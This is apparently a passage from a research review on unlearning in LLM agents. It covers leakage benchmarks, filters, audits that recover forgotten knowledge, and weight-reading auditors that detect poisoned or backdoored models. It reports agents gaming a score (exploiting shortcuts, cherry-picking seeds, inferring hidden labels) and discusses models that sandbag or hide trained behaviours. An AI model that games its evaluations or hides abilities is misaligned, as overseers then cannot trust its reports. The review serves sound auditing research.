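The averages fit this conclusion poorly. Memory raised the score on the other authors by 22 percentage points but on the forgotten ones by only 4. If the memory had held records of both groups, it should have helped with both about equally. The paper is also inconsistent about what the memory and web pages contained. The text describes both as built from the authors' profiles, but according to a figure caption, neither contains any record of the forgotten authors. If the caption is right, the 4-point rise may come from wording shared by answers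 about different authors, and the experiment doesn't test whether stored records undo unlearning.

The results with search are even harder to interpret, because the scores fell for both groups. Qwen returned an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of the questions, depending on the unlearning method. It also answered one question about Raven Marais with the childhood of a different author, Simon Makoni. Lin and colleagues suggest that Llama's altered knowledge conflicts with the search results. That may be so, but they didn't give the original models memory or search, so the models may have used the search tool badly even before unlearning.

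AUBench shows that a model's score when it works alone can be a poor guide to its score as an agent. Of the three methods, KL minimisation gave Qwen the lowest score on questions about the forgotten authors when the model worked alone, but the highest, 36.9%, when it had both memory and search. Search can't explain this, since the model used it for only 0.5% of those questions.

### K-Bench: checking everything the agent writes

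In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) controlled more strictly where the secret was. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 as the forget set. In each test, they put the secrets in only one place: the weights, the prompt, a collection of text passages or a database. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen3.5-9B, reasons in steps and has three lookup tools.

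An agent counts as leaking the secret on a question if the secret appears anywhere in its reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages or final answer, or in a summary that the team requests afterwards. Without unlearning, the Llama agent leaked the secret on 22% of questions when it was in the prompt, 60% when it was in the passages and 86% when it was in the database. Tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE found almost no leakage in these cases, because they question the model without the prompt or tools that hold the secret.

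Yu and colleagues correctly call this a gap in what the older benchmarks cover. TOFU and MUSE were designed to test weights, and here the agent read out a record that its developer had supplied, so no unlearning method failed. But the result means a company can't use a good score on either benchmark as evidence about its whole system.

Final answers also understate leakage when the secret is in the weights. The Mistral agent, which almost always completed its task, revealed the secret in its final answer on 19% of questions. Counting the summary as well raised the figure to 41.5%, so an evaluator who read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the leaks.

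### A broken agent that seems to have forgotten

One method in K-Bench trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. On Llama, it reduced the average share of each secret that leaked from 0.769 to 0.068. The reference model scored 0.067, so the unlearning looks almost perfect.

But after unlearning, the agent failed to complete the procedure with a proper final answer in 98% of its runs on the forget set, compared with 46% before. Yu and colleagues then skipped the agent's procedure, gave the model four possible answers to each question and took the one to which it assigned the highest probability. This answer was right 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the reference model and 25% for guessing, so the model could still recognise nearly all the secrets. Training on plain questions and answers had apparently damaged its ability to follow the agent's format.

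To avoid rewarding such failures, K-Bench combines three factors in its K-Score:

$$K=(1-L)\times(1-|\Delta_{\text{keep}}|)\times(1-\Delta_{\text{broken}})$$

- $L$ is the average share of each secret that leaks.
- $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is the change in how much the agent reveals about the people it should remember.
- $\Delta_{\text{broken}}$ is the increase in the share of runs that fail.

The broken Llama agent has a first factor of 0.93 and a last factor of about 0.48. Its published score of 0.184 therefore implies a middle factor of about 0.41, which means the agent had also lost much of what it should have kept. The untreated model ranks above it, with a score of 0.231.

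The K-Score still doesn't distinguish suppression from removal. On Qwen, the same method left an agent that failed in only 9% of runs and scored 0.700, but the model still picked the right answer 86% of the time when given four options.

Yu and colleagues also tested twenty published unlearning methods on the three models. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the treated agent failed in at least half of its runs on one of the two sets of people. FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, did best on Llama, RMU did best on Mistral, and LoKU, which changes only small added matrices, did best on Qwen. They conclude that none of the twenty methods demonstrably removed the secrets.

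The number of broken agents probably makes the methods look worse than they are. The untreated Llama agent already failed in about half of its runs, the team used the same settings for most methods, and ten of its versions of the methods differ from the published ones. Nobody retrained the models on the agent's format after unlearning, which might have repaired many of them. However, the models learned the secrets in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such recently learned facts easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

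### Unlearning weights and memory together

Wang and colleagues propose Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU) to stop a secret from passing between weights and memory. It clears the memory first, so that the model doesn't encounter the secret there while its weights are being retrained:

1. **Block.** SBU puts the records to delete on a blocklist, which memory searches consult.
2. **Trace.** It follows a graph that links each conversation to the summaries and other notes derived from it. It deletes entries that depend only on the blocked records and keeps those with other sources.
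3. **Delete.** It erases the records themselves and their embeddings.
4. **Retrain.** It trains the weights to give uninformative answers about the deleted material.

The loss for the last step is

$$L=L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{random}})\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The second measures how far the model's predictions $p_\theta$ on the forget set are from those of a network with random weights, $p_{\text{random}}$. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the temperature $T$ controls how evenly probability is spread in both models' predictions.

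Suppose there are four possible tokens, the random network gives each a probability of 0.25, and $T$ is 1. A model that gives the right token 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each has a divergence of about 1.22. If the model also gives every token 0.25, the divergence is zero and can't fall further, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

The second step can leave Falk's address in memory. If one summary covers both her delivery and a neighbour's, SBU keeps it because the neighbour's conversation still supports it. The paper's formal definition contradicts this procedure, since it requires deleting every note derived from Falk's conversation. Rewriting the shared summary without her details would remove her address and keep the neighbour's information.

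Wang and colleagues report that SBU improved privacy by 24.8% on medical question-answering benchmarks while accuracy stayed above 90%. They claim only that it reduces traces of the private information, not that it removes them all. The retraining step, like NPO, acts only on the model's outputs.

SBU also has no step for tools. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should unlearn the habit of searching for the information, too. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) addresses the related problem of making an agent forget a sequence of actions. It points out that this forgetting is hard to verify because existing membership inference tests work on tokens or documents and don't directly apply to sequences of actions.

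### Filtering around an unchanged model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and have other agents filter or rewrite its output. AegisLLM and *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, both from 2025, use this approach. To protect Ines Falk, for example, one agent could recognise questions about her, a second could rewrite the model's draft without the address, and a third could check the result. Protecting another person would take no training. But this approach is designed to suppress information, and the weights still hold whatever they held before.

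K-Bench didn't test such teams of agents, but it did test simpler filters. One of them, StaR, removes protected details from the agent's reasoning and answers. In a test with realistic birth dates in a database, it reduced the share of Llama's final answers that contained the date from 99.4% to 1.4%. The date still appeared in the tool results for 99.4% of questions. It had been there all along, although Yu and colleagues describe the secret as migrating to another channel. StaR therefore protected the date well from a user who saw only the final answer, but it gave no protection against someone who could read the agent's logs.

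Another method, ECO, acts earlier, replacing the person's name in the question with noise so that the agent can't look up the right record. With Llama, this reduced leaks to at most 0.5% of questions, wherever the secret was. But when the secrets were in the passages or the database, most of ECO's answers about the protected people gave another person's true address, occupation or employer. K-Bench doesn't count these as leaks, but a company that protected Falk this way could expose another customer.

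The team also told ECO which questions concerned protected people, which a real filter would have to work out. A test of another method, O3, shows that leakage depends heavily on how accurately those questions are detected. When a detector flags a question, O3 switches off the added weights that hold the secret. The untreated Llama agent leaked on 68% of questions. With O3 and a perfect detector, it leaked on none. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, it leaked about a ninth as often as the untreated agent, and with one that was right half the time, it leaked on 35% of questions.

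Filtering can protect against people who can only send prompts and see final answers, if the filter detects their questions. It doesn't protect against someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the filter.

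## Can agents check whether an edit or removal worked?

When an operator has an agent delete Ines Falk's address from a model, that agent can report immediately on whether the deletion worked, but the score it reports is usually the one it was trying to improve. A second agent that took no part in the edit could audit the model more independently, though it would have to find out for itself what information remains in the weights.

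### An agent that can see its own score

Wen and colleagues give a detailed account of what agents do when they work towards a score. Their study, from April 2026, didn't involve unlearning. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using only labels from a much weaker one, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers is better. The score was the performance gap recovered:

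$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s_{\text{method}}-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{true labels}}-s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $s_{\text{true labels}}$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents never saw the correct labels for the training or test data, but they could send predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as they wanted.

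Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written it. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best, or inferred hidden labels by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions. Wen's team had not predicted any of these methods, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment.

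According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Choosing among so many scored attempts probably still raised the 0.97 somewhat, so results on other data are a better guide. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on programming. One of the top methods produced no significant gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

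### How a lower score can mean better hiding

An unlearning agent rewarded for a low score on the forget set is in a similar position. Suppressing knowledge is usually an easier way to get a low score than removing it, so the agent is likely to find suppression first and then has no reason to continue, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

One might try to fix this by rewarding the agent for a low score on an internal test instead of on the model's answers. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, show how that can go wrong. Their test, J-Access, uses questions about TOFU's forgotten authors that the unlearned model no longer answers with the author's name. For each question, it estimates which words the activations in the middle and later layers are leading towards. If part of the name is among the top ten, the name counts as accessible. With $A$ as the share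 of questions where this happens, the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the name is accessible on 80% of questions in the original model, 10% in the reference model and 50% in the unlearned model, the score is $(50-10)/(80-10)=40/70=0.57$. A score of zero would mean the name is no more accessible than in the reference model, which never learned about the authors.

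Song's team applied the test to 398 published models that other researchers had unlearned with eight methods. In 85% of them, the names were more accessible than in the reference model, and the median score was 0.69. The scores also had some predictive value, since models with higher scores tended to need fewer steps of retraining to recover the knowledge (rank correlation −0.70). *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise found that knowledge remaining in a model's activations correlates strongly with the success of later attacks.

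The team then added a penalty to the unlearning loss for a high J-Access score, and retrained the resulting models on some of the forgotten authors to see how many answers about the others came back:

| Strength of the penalty | J-Access score | Share of answers revived | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.283 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.347 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.387 | 0.47 |

The penalty lowered the audit score, but more of the supposedly forgotten answers returned. A separate measure of how deeply the knowledge had been removed barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. The training had therefore hidden the knowledge from one test. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting on one benchmark, and it used gradient descent rather than an agent to search. It is still the most direct evidence that rewarding a low audit score can produce suppression. An agent that could write its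 own losses would have more ways to lower the score.

### Three safeguards and their limits

A separate evaluator stops the agent from changing the scoring code, reading the answers or misreporting its result. The agent can still learn from the scores themselves, as the weak-to-strong agents did. Wen's team found that limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. An evaluator also applies whatever measure its designers chose, even one that can't distinguish suppression from removal.

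Hidden tests catch edits that work only on the questions an agent practised on. They can also measure something the agent wasn't trying to improve, as Koltcov's hidden check of correct solutions did. But hidden questions may have the same flaw as the visible ones. In the weak-to-strong study, shortcuts in the mathematics and programming data also worked on test sets that the researchers had deliberately made different. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because each score the agent sees gives it some information about the test. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) scored a sealed pool of test templates only once. The researchers also plan to publish a cryptographic hash of the pool, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the questions.

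Execution records, such as WeightBench's ledger, show whether an agent broke the rules, for instance by training in secret. For *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), a study of agents that repair image models, researchers scanned every agent's transcript and scripts for forbidden steps. Under their direction, an AI coding assistant read each hit and logged a verdict before looking at the scores. It marked six runs as violations or borderline cases. In one, the agent matched up a layer's channels using Adam, an optimiser normally used for training. The rules forbade backpropagation but allowed programs that solve matching problems, so the record of what the agent did was not enough to settle whether it was allowed.

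A record is also useless if the agent can alter or delete it, so Wen's team kept its important logs outside the agents' working environment. Even a complete and accurate record describes only the procedure, and an agent can follow every rule and still leave Falk's address in the weights.

### Auditing a language model from its weights

An independent auditor needs a way to see what an edit left behind. The most ambitious way is to read the weights without running the model. Goworek and colleagues tested this by giving Astra two small language models as plain text, each with 190 million weights, and telling it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

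In a harder version, Astra saw a base model and two adapters. One adapter was harmless, for example making the model talk as if to a child. The other made it lie or run a scam, or contained a backdoor. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing:

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
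| Model poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter for lying or scams | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | 73% |

Only the first result is really convincing. Goworek and her co-authors concede that 7 of 10 isn't good evidence of better-than-chance performance. They take 23 of 32 as evidence that Astra could do the task, but those 32 tests reuse only two harmless and two malicious adapters. A superficial difference among these four could explain the result, and Astra's explanations did focus on how large the changes were in different layers.

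Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, even when it picked the right model. In all ten correct runs on the first task, it mistook for the trigger some rare tokens whose vectors looked trained in the poisoned model and untouched in the clean one. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. On the model poisoned later, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

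The experiment didn't include unlearned models, but they resemble the case that Astra found hard. An unlearned model is the original model plus a little further training, which spreads small changes over the weights. The model poisoned throughout training was easier to recognise because the researchers trained it separately from the start, so it differed far more from the clean one. An auditor of an unlearned model would also need to say what knowledge remains, and Astra failed at the comparable part of its task.

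### Reading the edges of a network

Goworek's team also examined how agents read networks that play simple games. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 tests, but did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights. Each first-layer weight in these networks corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that object and square stay small. A person can therefore see much of the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

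The team trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could recover more than the layout. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a network for Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but mistook the action that whacks a mole for one the player avoids. In a game where an asteroid dodges a spaceship's bullets, it missed that the ship was firing and called the game Frogger in all three runs. It did better once, when it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots because the player never left the middle row.

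The successful audit of the poisoned model fits this pattern, since the token vectors that revealed the poisoning came from the language model's input layer. But Meng and colleagues traced much of the recall of facts to MLPs in the middle of the network, where no board or vocabulary shows what a weight stands for.

Nazmus Sakib Ahmed reached a similar view in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers (about 125,000 each) and asked what the classifiers had learned. Opus was good at local arithmetic. It worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps from a running average that normally starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step. The average was near $0.9^3=0.729$.

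Opus was much worse at interpreting the numbers. One network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Opus described it as a classifier of animal photos and labeled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed also took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of ten image classes, and changed the order of its outputs. Opus still found the group of outputs for vehicles, but it named the classes using the dataset's standard order, so it was wrong about every pair it interpreted.

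Most of Ahmed's tests ran only once, and nobody could be expected to trace 125,000 weights by hand, so tools might help a great deal. Without them, an auditor could make the same kind of mistake about unlearning by recognising the typical traces of RMU in the weights and assuming that the knowledge is gone because RMU is meant to remove it. Another reason for caution is that the Claude models in WeightBench's infeasibility track couldn't tell a blocked ability from a missing one.

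### Searching for knowledge that remains

Agents have more success when they can question the model. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for knowledge left after unlearning. It uses an evolutionary loop like that of EvoMU, which two of the same researchers developed. One language model writes many variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge rates how much each answer reveals. The best variants become the basis for new ones, up to 4,220 per question.

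On TOFU-10%, REBEL recovered 60% of the forgotten answers from a model unlearned with SimNPO, while direct questions recovered 2%. Asking each question 1,000 times with a fixed attack prompt recovered 45%. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, REBEL raised the score of a model trained to answer "I don't know" from 32% to 93%, and that of a model unlearned with gradient difference from 21% to 31%.

These figures overstate what an ordinary attacker could learn, because the model that writes the prompts is given the hidden answer. Its prompts may hint at that answer or steer the target towards one of four options. Steering can't fully explain the figures, because it would probably have raised the result for gradient difference above 31% too, unless the model unlearned with that method had stopped responding sensibly to prompts. Running the same search on a model that never learned the answers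 would show how much steering contributes, but Rybak and colleagues compare REBEL only with direct and repeated questions.

REBEL's results also differed from those of a relearning test. On WMDP, models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO relearned the biology at a similar pace, but REBEL reached 60% on the NPO models and 33% on the SimNPO models. A good result on one kind of audit therefore can't replace the other. Rybak's team suggests training models against the prompts REBEL finds, which could strengthen the models. But REBEL would then no longer be an independent test, for the reason Song's experiment shows.

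### Teaching a model to report on itself

Another approach is to have the model describe what fine-tuning taught it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They trained one adapter on all these copies so that each copy described its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned copy whose behaviour is unknown.

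The team tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model. Its guesses included the right behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter can thus describe hidden behaviours in words, which Astra couldn't do from the weights.

The case closest to unlearning is sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability it has. On two models that ten earlier detection methods had failed to expose reliably, 33.0% of the adapter's reports mentioned sandbagging. On comparable models that didn't sandbag, the figure was 15.8%. If one model in ten were hiding an ability, a single such report would raise the probability only to

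$$\frac{0.1\times0.330}{0.1\times0.330+0.9\times0.158}=19\%$$

Many reports from one model would give more evidence than one, but they are not independent. Shenoy's team also warns that the adapter often produces reports of behaviours from its training set when the model has none of them.

Nobody in this study tested the adapter on removed knowledge. That would be a different task, because the adapter learned to describe behaviours that fine-tuning added. It might report that a model avoids questions about Ines Falk, which would be useful evidence of suppression. If it reported nothing, that would be only weak evidence of removal, because it never learned to report knowledge that a model retains but doesn't output.

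### What an auditor would need for a certificate

An auditor first needs direct access to the weights, without any prompts or software the developer has added around them. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an auditor with this access can undo any unlearning that only adds an instruction to the prompt or changes how the software picks tokens.

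The auditor must also check for copies outside the weights, because Yu and colleagues found that tests of the model alone miss them. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It deletes information from an agent's stored data while the weights stay fixed, then checks whether the agent reconstructs it, saves it again and recalls it in a new session.

Much of what an auditor needs already exists, at least for research models:

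| Requirement | What exists |
|---|---|
| Access to the bare weights | Open models; for closed models, only if the developer agrees |
| A reference model that never learned the material | TOFU and the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, but nothing for most real requests |
| Questions the editor agent never saw, scored once | The sealed pool in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* |
| Several kinds of attack, with limits set in advance | Rewording, REBEL, compression and retraining |
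| A record that the editor agent can't alter | WeightBench's ledger, for benchmark tasks |
| Checks of memory and tools | K-Bench and *AfterDeleteBench* |
| A known error rate for the auditor | Nothing yet for agents that audit removal |

The last requirement seems the most neglected. To meet it, researchers would give an auditing agent a mixture of models in which some knowledge is only hidden and models that never had it, without saying which is which. By the $3/n$ rule, the agent would have to correctly identify about 60 models with hidden knowledge in a row to support a claim that it misses fewer than 5% of them. The 398 models that Song and colleagues examined could supply most of the models for this test, since retraining shows which of them recover their knowledge.

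Even an auditor with a low error rate might be unable to certify that one particular fact was removed. Song's team tested whether J-Access could predict which answers would return after retraining. Given one answer that returned and one that didn't, the version of the test they had fixed in advance ranked the returning answer higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The best alternative did so 58.2% of the time. The team suspects that unlearning often blocks a shared route by which the model retrieves many facts, so retraining on a few of them reopens it for others, regardless of the traces each fact left. If so, an auditor could estimate how many of a thousand deleted addresses would return, but not whether Ines Falk's would.
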